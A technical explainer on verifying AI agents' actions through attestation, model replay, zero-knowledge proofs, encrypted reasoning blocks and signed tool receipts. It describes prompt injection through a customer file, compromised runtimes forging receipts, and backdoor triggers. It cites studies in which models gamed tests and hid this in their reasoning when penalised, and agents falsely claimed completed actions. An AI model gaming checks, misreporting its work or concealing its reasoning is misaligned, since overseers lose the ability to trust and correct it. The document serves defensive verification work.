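The hourly price rose 18.5-fold, from 1.04 to 19.2 US cents, but this compares two machines of different sizes. The TEE has to hold a whole operating system kernel and all the agent's software in memory, so the small machine that is normally enough for OpenClaw could not be used. A company that already runs its agent on a large server would see a smaller increase.

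A gate could use the same method to check that approved, unaltered software assembled the refund package. In that case, d should cover the whole package and a one-time number from the gate. In one version of the system, which Jin and colleagues demonstrated on Telegram, d covers the response but not the user's message. The context is clear in their example because the user asks about investing in a new crypto token and the answer mentions the token, but an attested response that just read "Approved" could belong to any request.

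### What attested software can still get wrong

The content guardrail in these tests was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 59% of the messages it flagged were actually unsafe. Every unsafe message it missed could have come with a valid attestation. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and write an agent that gets around it.

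The attested code also relied on GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard, which both ran on servers outside the TEE. The wrapper reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to model providers. The attestation shows that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and handled the reply as its code specifies, but not which model produced the reply. Jin and colleagues say that each verifier has to decide whether to trust such external services.

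The private agent is another risk because it runs in the same TEE as the guardrail. If it can execute arbitrary commands, it might switch the guardrail off without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts, not code. That makes the attestation more reliable but excludes many agents that companies would want to run.

Attestation doesn't stop prompt injection either. If hidden instructions in a customer's PDF set the risk rating, the attestation is still valid. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system meant to attest whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do. Somebody has to turn that job into rules about behaviour, and those rules are closer to the gate's policy than to a proof of origin.

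Attestation also moves trust to whoever makes the hardware or runs the cloud. Jin and colleagues have to assume that AWS measures code correctly and protects its signing keys. Researchers have published physical attacks on TEEs, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the threat model for Nvidia's H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A company that already runs everything on AWS takes on little extra risk by trusting it here too, but physical access is a more serious concern for a bank that receives packages from a stranger's data centre.

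The gate also needs an up-to-date list of approved digests, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* points out. If the shop leaves a version with a known flaw on the list, the gate will still accept that version because its digest matches.

### Re-running the model

A verifier can check which model produced an output by running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the results. In Zhou's procedure, the record holds the input, the model version and the random seed, which fixes the model's random choices. The sender must sign the input, because otherwise a compromised agent could invent an input that fits its output.

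Identical settings don't guarantee identical text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the results of ordinary floating-point arithmetic depend on the order of operations, which varies with the software and with how many requests the server handles together. The differences are tiny, but one that changes a single word can change all the text after it.

Zhou measured the effect on nine models from seven companies, with randomness set to zero. The score, CharMatch, is the share of character positions at which two outputs match. Repeated runs of the same model scored between 0.169 (Kimi K2.5) and 0.987 (Claude Haiku 4.5), while outputs from different models averaged 0.114.

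CharMatch exaggerates small differences. "The refund is within policy." and "This refund is within policy." agree at only 2 of 29 positions, a score of 0.07, because the extra letter shifts the rest of the sentence. Zhou therefore adds other measures, such as word overlap. For prose, Zhou proposes accepting a CharMatch of 0.10 or more, but outputs from two different models score higher than that on average, so a substituted model would often pass. Later in the paper, Zhou finds a better threshold of 0.146.

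A match is weak evidence of which model ran when the output is short and structured. Same-model and different-model scores differed most for mathematics, by a factor of 12.2, and least for JSON, by a factor of 2.6, presumably because different models write similar JSON. For example, almost any competent model asked to refund order 4417 would produce nearly the same tool call. A match does still show that the declared model would have made that request.

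Better comparisons use the model's probabilities. According to Zhou, *DiFR* (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are identical on a re-run with fixed settings. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates how likely an honest re-run with the same seed is to produce each token, so a verifier can tell harmless variation from suspicious changes.

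A verifier doesn't have to re-run everything. If a substituted model gives noticeably different output on a share ε of requests, it passes n random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that to 1% gives the largest share that could plausibly escape:

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

After 50 clean checks, ε is about 9%, and after 200 it is 2.3%. This is useful against a provider that quietly uses a cheaper model, but much less useful against a model altered to misbehave for one particular customer. Zhou tested models with hidden triggers, and replay detected at least 90% of them in every configuration. But replay detected them because the training that planted the triggers had also changed the models' ordinary output. Zhou leaves open whether a more careful attacker could plant triggers without changing that output.

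Re-running the model takes about as much computation as the original run, and whoever does it needs access to the same model. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model don't have its weights (the numbers that define the model) or its hidden prompts, and usually don't have the seed. The shop can send the recorded input to the provider again, which could reveal that an agent program altered the first reply, but not that the provider used the wrong model both times.

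Zhou also shows that one unverifiable agent weakens the verification of every agent after it in the chain. If the support agent works from a summary written by an agent that nobody can re-run, a successful replay of the support agent shows only that the declared model would respond to that summary as recorded, not where the summary came from.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of the model's computation

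A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an output without revealing the weights or re-running the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights much as a digest would. For each response, it then creates a proof that the committed model produces this output from the given prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the response can check the proof.

Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If a provider claims that the product of A and B is C, a checker can pick a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a single column, which is far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ.

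Solberg's system, Sable, applies a more elaborate version of this idea to a whole model. It expresses every step as equations between whole numbers, commits to all the intermediate values, and tests the equations at random points. The random choices come from hashing the proof's earlier parts, so the provider can't pick convenient ones. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³, which is roughly the chance that one attempt at a false proof succeeds.

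Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. *DiFR* cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, at 803 seconds per token. Newer systems prove many tokens together. The table also includes FlashProve and zkLLM. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. zkLLM is an older system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured for comparison.

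| System | Model | Tokens covered | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

The FlashProve figures come from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The nine-second figure is an average, since a batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes. VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Proving time also depends on hardware. On ordinary processors, the system in *Bits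 Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took 526 seconds to prove just 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019.

Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard server. The cost can still be modest. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which is little compared with an 80-dollar refund. Proving and checking take almost two minutes, which would be tolerable for a refund but not for a live chat, and an agent often calls its model several times for one task.

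The two newest systems, FlashProve and Sable, also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice for the next token. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including random choices and the point where the model stopped. But its proofs reveal some information about the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only models with public weights.

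Both systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, which makes the result exactly repeatable but slightly different. In Sable, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The model can still be good despite these mismatches, and on the newer Qwen3 models Solberg found a difference of less than two percentage points between the two versions on two standard tests. But the provider has to serve the whole-number version to customers, because a proof about that version doesn't guarantee anything about a reply from the original.

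Song's alternative uses the normal model. The provider records the run, commits to the record and then proves a random sample of its steps, allowing for normal rounding errors. If half the work is bad, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that retried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing. However, the default threshold is weak, because a provider could skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass. The method is also at an early stage, and proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

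Software can have faults even when the proof system it implements is correct. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound. But Help Net Security reports that the developers don't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs.

For the refund on order 4417, a valid proof would show that a particular model, given a particular input, produced this request. Providers can already sign their models' reasoning with far less computation, but relying on those signatures means trusting the provider. Even the most computationally demanding proof does not cover where the input came from, so it would still verify if a compromised agent program had made up the order lookup. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from what FlashProve-Next guarantees. A signed receipt from the database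 would address that gap with a tiny fraction of the computation.

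## Signed reasoning in the Claude and OpenAI interfaces

Most leading models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the raw text secret, but both can send it encrypted to the customer's program and check it when the program returns it. This is the most widely deployed form of authenticated reasoning, but the two companies built it for other purposes, and it gives a gate much less assurance than the name of Anthropic's "signature" field suggests.

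### Why the reasoning passes through the customer's program

The interface that programs use to reach Claude is stateless, which means, as Anthropic explains, that the program sends the full conversation with every request. This causes a problem when the model stops to call a tool, because its unfinished reasoning has to come back too. For the refund on order 4417, the exchange goes like this:

1. The agent's program sends the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and the customer's complaint.
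2. The model reasons about the complaint and asks for an order lookup. The provider returns the tool call along with an encrypted block that contains the reasoning.
3. The program runs the lookup and sends back the earlier messages, the tool call, the unchanged block and the lookup result.
4. The provider checks and decrypts the block, and the model continues with its earlier reasoning in view.

If the program left out the block, the model's input would include the lookup request but not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, reports that returning the reasoning improved results on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, by about 3%.

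OpenAI can also store the reasoning, so the program only has to send an identifier. For customers whose data rules forbid this, OpenAI decrypts the returned block in memory, uses it for the next response and then discards it.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning as plain text. From Claude 4 onwards, Anthropic returned a summary instead, which it said would prevent misuse.

### What Green found

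The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) examined these blocks in May after noticing an error message about a signature. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, he concluded that they appear to use authenticated encryption, which uses a secret key both to hide a text and to make any change to it detectable. The blocks grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning, and changing any of the encrypted data produced an error.

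Green found no actual signature in Anthropic's "signature" field. A gate could check a public-key signature, but it would need the secret key to check authenticated encryption. Green worked from outside the companies, and he calls his diagram of OpenAI's format partly a guess. Anthropic's *Thinking* supports his reading for Claude. It describes the field as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the API (the interface that programs call) uses to verify that Claude generated the block.

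Both providers rejected altered blocks, but Green found that they accepted old, unaltered ones, even in a different session under a different account. Most of these blocks had no visible effect in the new session, but in one case the model mentioned, unprompted, a number it had reasoned about in the original session. So the model was at least sometimes reading the old reasoning.

The blocks had origin and integrity but not freshness, in the terms used for the refund package. The encryption worked as intended, but nothing tied a block to one conversation, so a genuine block could be about a different customer's order.

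The result for OpenAI needs qualifying, because other users found that its interface refused blocks from a different account. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a failure in LiteLLM, software that spreads requests across several model accounts. In February, three months before Green's post, OpenAI's interface was rejecting blocks from another organisation. In *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user got the same error after switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key. OpenAI may have applied the check on some routes and not others, but none of these reports shows whether it did. When Green reported his findings, OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them.

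Anthropic told Green that it saw no security implications in replayed blocks, though it might add a warning for developers. Green still thought both companies should prevent reuse across sessions and accounts.

### Tying a block to its conversation

Anthropic later did much of this, but its stated purpose was to prevent distillation, in which somebody trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* announces that the API now checks whether a reasoning block has come back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. Anthropic says that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the part of the conversation before a block, and that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts.

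Anthropic introduced the history check in stages, starting with new accounts, where it saw most of the abuse. On some models, Anthropic also limits the use of each block to the account that created it and any linked accounts, such as others in the same parent organisation.

| Model | History check: accounts created from 31 August 2026 | History check: older accounts | Block limited to creating or linked accounts |
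|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The account limit also protects privacy. Reasoning can contain personal details that nobody can see in the encrypted text, and without the limit, a leaked transcript would expose them to whoever found it.

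Suppose the model saw a lookup result listing order 4417 as "not delivered", and the agent's program later changes that line to "delivered". Under the history check, any reasoning that followed the line no longer matches the history, so the API rejects the request. But if a compromised program changes the result before the model sees it, the history stays consistent and the check passes.

The check also doesn't limit a block's age. The developer version of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* lists three things that a block is tied to: what came before it, the model and the account. Time isn't one of them, so an old conversation still passes if a program sends it back in full, from the right account and to a suitable model. This lets customers resume work after a break, but a gate would need its own one-time number to tell today's refund request from last month's.

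If the check finds edited history, the API returns an error unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. If a block comes from the wrong account, the API never returns an error. It drops the block, and the model answers without that reasoning. This keeps a customer's software running, but it is the opposite of the fail-safe default that a gate needs. The API's response can list the dropped blocks, so a program that checks the list can detect this, but a gate that sees only the agent's package cannot.

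OpenAI has made similar changes. Its current documentation for reasoning models says that the API removes reasoning when a customer changes organisation, switches model family or moves to a less capable model, and calls this a safeguard against distillation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the API also removes reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it or if the end-user identifier has changed.

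The two companies treat deletions differently. In OpenAI's system, deleting a whole earlier item doesn't by itself count as changing the history, provided the remaining items are unedited. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* describes error messages that can give missing content as the cause. For a refund, a deletion could matter as much as an edit. If the agent's program deleted the lookup showing that order 4417 had already been refunded, the deletion alone would not cause OpenAI's API to remove the later reasoning.

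The stricter check can also interfere with other safeguards. Some companies strip card numbers or injected instructions from an agent's history. Anthropic tells developers who do this to remove every reasoning block after the first appearance of the deleted text, since the reasoning may repeat it. The company then loses the model's authenticated reasoning from that point on.

### What reaches the gate

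The shop's gate doesn't have the provider's key, so if support-agent-02 attaches a reasoning block to its refund package, the gate receives a long string of characters that it can't read or verify. It can measure the string's length, which roughly indicates how much the model wrote. But Green showed that the amount of reasoning can itself reveal a secret from the developer's instructions that the model had refused to disclose.

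The gate could ask the provider to check the block by sending the whole conversation from a linked account. If the provider used the block, that would be good evidence that one of its models produced this reasoning after these exact messages. But the gate would have to pay for another model response and confirm that the API hadn't silently dropped the block, and it still couldn't read the reasoning.

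The readable text is a summary of the model's reasoning. On Claude, a different model writes it, and the model that did the reasoning is not given the summary. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but no display setting returns the original reasoning. On newer Claude models, the API omits the summary unless the developer requests it. OpenAI also provides summaries only on request.

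Anthropic's interface gives the summary some protection. According to Anthropic, the API returns an error if a program sends back the latest assistant message with edited reasoning text. If the API left the summary out and the program adds its own text there, the API ignores it and uses the encrypted copy. However, the documented error covers only the latest message, and Green had reported in May that he could change everything in an Anthropic block except the encrypted fields.

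These protections apply only to text that goes back to Anthropic. The agent's program could take a real block, write beside it "Looked up order 4417, no earlier refund, within policy", and submit both to the gate. This package never passes through the API, so the API can't reject it. The reviewer has no way to check that the encrypted block is connected to the sentence next to it, but might reasonably assume that the block authenticates the sentence.

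A company can avoid this by collecting the summary itself. If all calls to the model go through a proxy that the agent cannot control, the proxy receives the provider's response directly and can give the gate an unaltered copy. The proxy's connection to the provider is then the evidence of where the summary came from, so the gate doesn't need the encrypted block. The summary is still another model's paraphrase, but the agent's program hasn't rewritten it.

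The blocks may also be incomplete. The LessWrong post *Model reasoning appearing outside signed thinking blocks* gives examples of a model's apparent reasoning in ordinary output and in comments inside code it sent to a tool. These are one user's observations and don't show how common this is. Claude also often skips reasoning on requests it judges simple, which could well include a routine refund, so a gate that treated a missing block as suspicious would flag many honest requests.

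Open-weight models avoid the secrecy problem. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that whoever runs the gpt-oss models has access to their raw reasoning. But the shop then has to verify for itself that the model produced that text, for instance by running the model inside a trusted execution environment.

### Authentic reasoning can omit the real reason

Even if the gate had access to the full reasoning and could confirm that it was authentic, this would show only what the model wrote before requesting the refund, not whether the text faithfully reflects what led to the request. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a separate record of the model's real reasons to compare with the text. Researchers get around this by planting a reason themselves.

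In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models mention hints that change their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer and grading code that contained it. If a model changed to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

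Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six environments where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six environments, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

A hidden instruction in a customer's PDF could work like one of these hints. The model might rate the refund as low risk because of that instruction, then write that the amount is small and the customer's complaint is plausible. The block containing this text would pass every check that Anthropic or OpenAI makes. It would also be consistent with the database, because both statements could be true without being the reason for the rating.

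The percentages don't transfer directly to approval requests, because the main experiment used models from early 2025 and exam questions. It counted only cases where a planted hint had changed the answer, so a rate of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of all reasoning is unfaithful. The experiment still shows that a model can leave a decisive influence out of its reasoning, and a gate can't detect this from the text alone.

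### What imperfect reasoning can still reveal

A model's reasoning can be useful even when it leaves things out, especially if it wasn't written to serve as evidence. It sometimes includes plans that the model's actions alone would not reveal.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested how much reading a model's reasoning helps to detect cheating. They studied an OpenAI model during training on programming tasks, where it had found ways to pass without solving the problem, such as making the program exit before all the tests had run. GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, caught 60% of cases when it saw only the other model's actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. Reading the reasoning therefore let GPT-4o supervise a more capable model.

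*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) challenged the pessimistic reading of Chen and colleagues' results more directly. A model can follow a simple clue without writing anything down. METR used clues so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the clue. METR argues that reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to do the task, as it would for many of the most dangerous things an agent might attempt. For example, it would be hard to plan a long fraud across several accounts without written reasoning.

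This is a strong argument for reading the reasoning, but it applies less well to small approvals. Deciding to refund 80 dollars takes so little reasoning that a bad influence could easily leave no trace in the text. Moving a company's customer records to a new server takes many more steps, so the reasoning behind that request is more likely to show if something is wrong.

The benefit also depends on how people use the reasoning. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model in training for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A shop that trained its agent to produce reasoning that the gate approves of could get the same result, with reasoning that looks better but gives the gate less information.

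A gate should treat reasoning much as it treats agents' reports, trusting admissions more than claims of success. If the agent mentions in its reasoning an instruction found in a customer's attachment, the gate can move the request from allow to review, but reassuring reasoning should not move a request from review to allow. In the *VeriWeave Govern* scheme, this would mean adding a review rule for worrying reasoning but never accepting reasoning as the evidence required by an allow rule.

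Authentication makes this kind of monitoring more reliable. A compromised program could delete the worrying sentence before the reasoning reached the gate, to get the refund approved, so whoever checks the reasoning needs a copy that the program couldn't change. For closed models, only the provider can read such a copy in full. Anthropic or OpenAI could search the raw reasoning for signs of misuse, but the shop's gate has to work from a summary that may omit the worrying sentence.

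## Signed receipts for tool calls

A reviewer can check whether the agent looked up order 4417 more easily than why it asked for the refund, because the lookup happens outside the model. The program that runs the lookup can sign a receipt stating what it ran and what came back. A model without access to the signing key can still falsely write "Looked up order 4417", but it can't forge the receipt.

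### Matching a claim to a receipt

NabaOS, a system published in March 2026, creates receipts in its runtime, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls. For the order lookup, a receipt might look like this:

| Field | Example | Covered by the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | r-108 | Yes |
| Tool name | order_lookup | Yes |
| Input digest | Digest of the order number, 4417 | Yes |
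| Output digest | Digest of the full order record | Yes |
| Time | 14:02:10 | Yes |
| Result count | 1 | No |
| Extracted facts | Delivered; 80 dollars paid | No |

The signature is an HMAC, the shared-key code described earlier. Writing ‖ for joining values end to end, the runtime computes:

signature = HMAC(key, identifier ‖ tool name ‖ input digest ‖ output digest ‖ time)

Suppose the trace in the refund package contains the sentence "Order 4417 was delivered damaged" and cites receipt r-108. The gate first looks for r-108. If the receipt doesn't exist, the model made up the lookup. If it does, the gate recomputes the HMAC to confirm that the receipt is genuine, then compares the sentence with the lookup's output. Here the order record supports "delivered" but contains nothing about damage. The model added "damaged" from the customer's complaint.

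NabaOS tries to separate such mixtures by having the model label each claim with its source. The five labels are direct tool output, inference, outside testimony, absence and unsupported opinion. They come from Nyaya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies ways of knowing. "Delivered" would be labeled as tool output and "damaged" as the customer's testimony. The gate can then check "delivered" against the receipt, while the shop's policy determines whether a customer's word is enough for 80 dollars.

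The absence label matters most for a second refund. To support "There was no earlier refund", the package needs a receipt for the refund-history check with a result count of zero. A count of 1 would contradict the claim. But a zero covers only what the tool searched. If the agent searched only the last 30 days, a genuine receipt with no results doesn't rule out a refund two months ago. The gate must therefore also check the input, which also catches an agent that looked up order 4471 by mistake.

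### The unsigned result count

The signature formula in the NabaOS paper covers five values, and neither the result count nor the extracted facts are among them. The formula therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that changing the count invalidates the signature.

Suppose the refund-history check finds one earlier refund on order 4417. The runtime signs the receipt, but a compromised program changes the count from 1 to 0 and deletes the extracted fact before passing the receipt to the gate. The five signed values are unchanged, so the HMAC still verifies. The claim of no earlier refund now matches the receipt, and the customer gets another 80 dollars.

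The gate can close this gap by ignoring the unsigned fields and working from the output itself:

1. Obtain the full output of the refund-history check.
2. Compute its digest and compare that with the signed output digest.
3. Count the refunds in the output and read off any facts the policy needs.
4. Compare the agent's claim with those results.

An output that an attacker has edited to hide the refund fails at step 2. The runtime and the gate must use the same canonical form, or unedited outputs will fail there too.

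The gap does little harm inside NabaOS because the runtime that makes the receipts also checks them, and the model can't edit them. It becomes dangerous when receipts reach a separate gate through software that somebody could have compromised, as they do in the refund package.

Another approach is to sign more of the receipt. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires a signature over the canonical form of the whole receipt, including the outcome of the call. The gate can then rely on a signed count without seeing the output, as long as it trusts the runtime to count correctly.

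In the proposed internet standard *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), receipts identify a tool call's inputs and outputs without disclosing their contents. This helps when the output is private. An order record, for example, may include the customer's address, which the gate doesn't need. A gate that receives only the receipt can confirm that a lookup took place and succeeded, but it must get the record separately to check a claim about what the lookup found.

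### Tests on injected errors

The NabaOS developers injected six kinds of error into 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, then tested the system on them. The table compares the system's detection rates with those of two other methods, a small classifier trained on features of the response and a check that asks the model the same question twice and flags differences.

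| Injected error | NabaOS | Classifier | Asking twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated tool call | 94.2% | 65% | 38% |
| False claim of absence | 91.3% | 60% | 35% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% | 41% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% | 52% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% | 55% |
| Fabricated source | 78.4% | 58% | 48% |

NabaOS also raised false alarms in 4% of clean scenarios, compared with 10% for the classifier and 12% for asking twice. Checking a response took less than 15 milliseconds. Zero-knowledge proofs take far longer and verify that the model's computation was done correctly, not that its output is true.

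These rates probably overstate how well the system would work in practice, because the injected errors, such as wrong counts and wrong facts, closely match the fields of a receipt. Real misreporting matches them less closely. For example, the agent in Yang and colleagues' study that uploaded its changes to the wrong repository would have had a genuine receipt for the upload.

The search for a receipt missed 5.8% of fabricated calls. The search is exact, but the software must first recognise that a sentence makes a claim about a tool call and work out which one. NabaOS relies on the model's labels for this step. Claude followed the labelling instructions 92% of the time and open models 85%, and NabaOS treats unlabelled responses as ungrounded. If a model wrongly labels a guess as tool output, the software has to fall back on rough comparisons with the extracted facts. Injected instructions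 could also cause the model to mislabel its claims.

NabaOS also rates how trustworthy each response is. Of the claims it rated "unreliable", 23.4% were true, so a gate that denied every request with that rating would reject some that make true claims. When a match fails, sending the request for review is better than denying it.

For a small approval like the refund, the gate can avoid the labelling problem. The shop's policy depends only on whether order 4417 exists, what the customer paid and whether there was an earlier refund. The gate can read all three facts from outputs that match signed receipts and ignore the agent's sentences. Matching prose to receipts is more useful when a person will read the trace, because a reviewer may believe a false sentence even if the correct record is attached.

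### Keeping the key away from the agent

ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* describes a version of the NabaOS design that already ships in ZeroClaw, a program for running agents. ZeroClaw computes its HMAC over the tool name, the arguments, the full result and the time, so if anyone alters a count in the result, the HMAC no longer matches. It then adds the receipt to the result text that the model sees. This takes less than a millisecond per call.

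ZeroClaw keeps its key only in memory and generates a new one at each restart. This makes the key hard to steal, but receipts from before a restart can no longer be checked, so they can't serve as evidence in a later dispute. ZeroClaw also uses the same key for every conversation in the process, and a receipt doesn't record which conversation it came from. A genuine receipt from another customer's chat would therefore verify in this one, and the gate would have to reject it based on the wrong order number or an old timestamp. ZeroClaw issues receipts for blocked calls too, so a valid receipt doesn't by itself show that the tool ran.

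A compromised runtime is a more basic problem for both systems. If the program that runs the agent also holds the key, an attacker who takes over that program can sign a receipt for a lookup that never happened. The receipts are also HMACs, so a gate needs the signing key to check them and could use it to forge them.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) addresses both weaknesses with a separate signing process that sits between the agent and its tool servers and passes on their MCP messages. The process signs receipts with Ed25519, a public-key method, so the gate can't forge them. It also removes the signing key from the settings it passes to the tool servers. But if the key is in a file on the same machine, the process has to run under its own user account. Otherwise, any program under the agent's account could read the file.

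The signed receipt covers the arguments, a digest of the output and two flags, one for whether the tool ran and one for whether it succeeded. For a refund call, there are four possible outcomes:

| What happened | Tool ran | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The payment server issued the refund | Yes | Yes |
| The server tried and returned an error | Yes | No |
| The server rejected the request because a field was invalid | No | No |
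| The server crashed during the call | Yes | No |

Only a receipt with both flags set to "yes" can support the claim "I have issued the refund". In the case of the crash, the server may have sent the money before it failed. The receipt correctly gives no support for a claim of success, but it doesn't prove that the refund failed either, so an agent that tries again could issue the refund twice.

In Maxwell's tests, the process classified all 40 calls correctly, ten for each outcome, and the log rejected all 200 altered receipts. Interpreting what agents write was harder. A small language model looks for sentences that claim a completed action, and fixed rules then compare the action and its target with the successful receipts. This method was right on 93.2% of 250 prepared examples, but 100 of them came from chats in which the agent had no tools, so there were no receipts to compare.

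A smaller test with 60 live agent replies is more informative. The software caught 25 of the 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 honest replies. Without receipts, its accuracy fell from 76.67% to 58.33%, and the published rates imply that it caught the same number of false claims but flagged 24 honest replies. The receipts therefore mainly reduced false alarms. Of the 13 that remained, seven were sentences where the agent admitted that an attempt had failed, and six involved tool names the rules didn't cover, such as execute_sql.

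Maxwell accepts these false alarms because each one only causes a retry, whereas a missed false claim could corrupt later work. At the shop, a false alarm would instead send an honest refund request to a person. Mistral NeMo, a general language model with 12 billion parameters, was right in 80% of the live cases when given the list of executed calls, although the difference was too small to be statistically significant. It took 72 milliseconds, almost eight times as long, which hardly matters for a refund.

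Epistemic Guard checks claims about actions that change something, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. It would not test "Order 4417 was delivered damaged", because that claim is about what a record contains. To check such a claim, the gate has to compare it with a particular part of the output.

### Tying a claim to its passage

An agent can attach genuine evidence to the wrong claim. For example, it might read the record for order 4471, which has no earlier refund, and cite that record in a statement about order 4417. The record and the log of the lookup are both authentic, but they don't support the claim.

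Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tie the pieces together with one digest. Their software first notes exactly where the claim appears in the agent's output and which passage the agent cites for it, down to the first and last character. It then computes:

D = SHA-256(L ‖ E ‖ C ‖ P ‖ R ‖ M)

L is a fixed label that marks this kind of record. E is a digest of everything the agent did in this run, in order, up to its answer. C is a digest of the claim, and P is the claim's position in the output. R is a digest of the cited passages, and M is a digest of the run's details, including which document versions were available. Replacing the claim, the passage, the version or the run changes at least one of these values and therefore changes D.

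The researchers tested this with 1,280 substitutions of ten kinds, and the software detected 1,275. Checking the joint record took about half a millisecond. They also tried a simpler arrangement, with the citation and the activity log as separate records sharing a run number. This caught 94.5% of records swapped between runs but only 22.7% of claims moved to other evidence, because a run number only shows that two records belong to the same job, which may have involved several orders.

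Despite the name, these receipts are not signed. Hu and colleagues assume that the program recording the run is honest, and they use ordinary digests to detect later changes. An attacker who could rewrite the whole record could also compute a new D, and nobody could detect the change unless somebody had stored the original elsewhere. The method therefore complements a signed tool receipt, which can show where the passage came from.

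A correct link also doesn't mean that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues had two people judge 384 pairs of claims and passages, with a third person settling disagreements. A check that accepted every claim with a valid receipt let through 93.75% of the unsupported ones. The researchers compared this with several ways of reading the passage:

| Check | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims accepted |
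|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt only | 93.75% | 98.96% |
| At least half of the claim's words appear in the passage | 32.29% | 88.54% |
| Language model as judge | 11.98% | 88.54% |
| Word overlap plus rules for numbers, names, dates and opposites | 7.29% | 85.42% |

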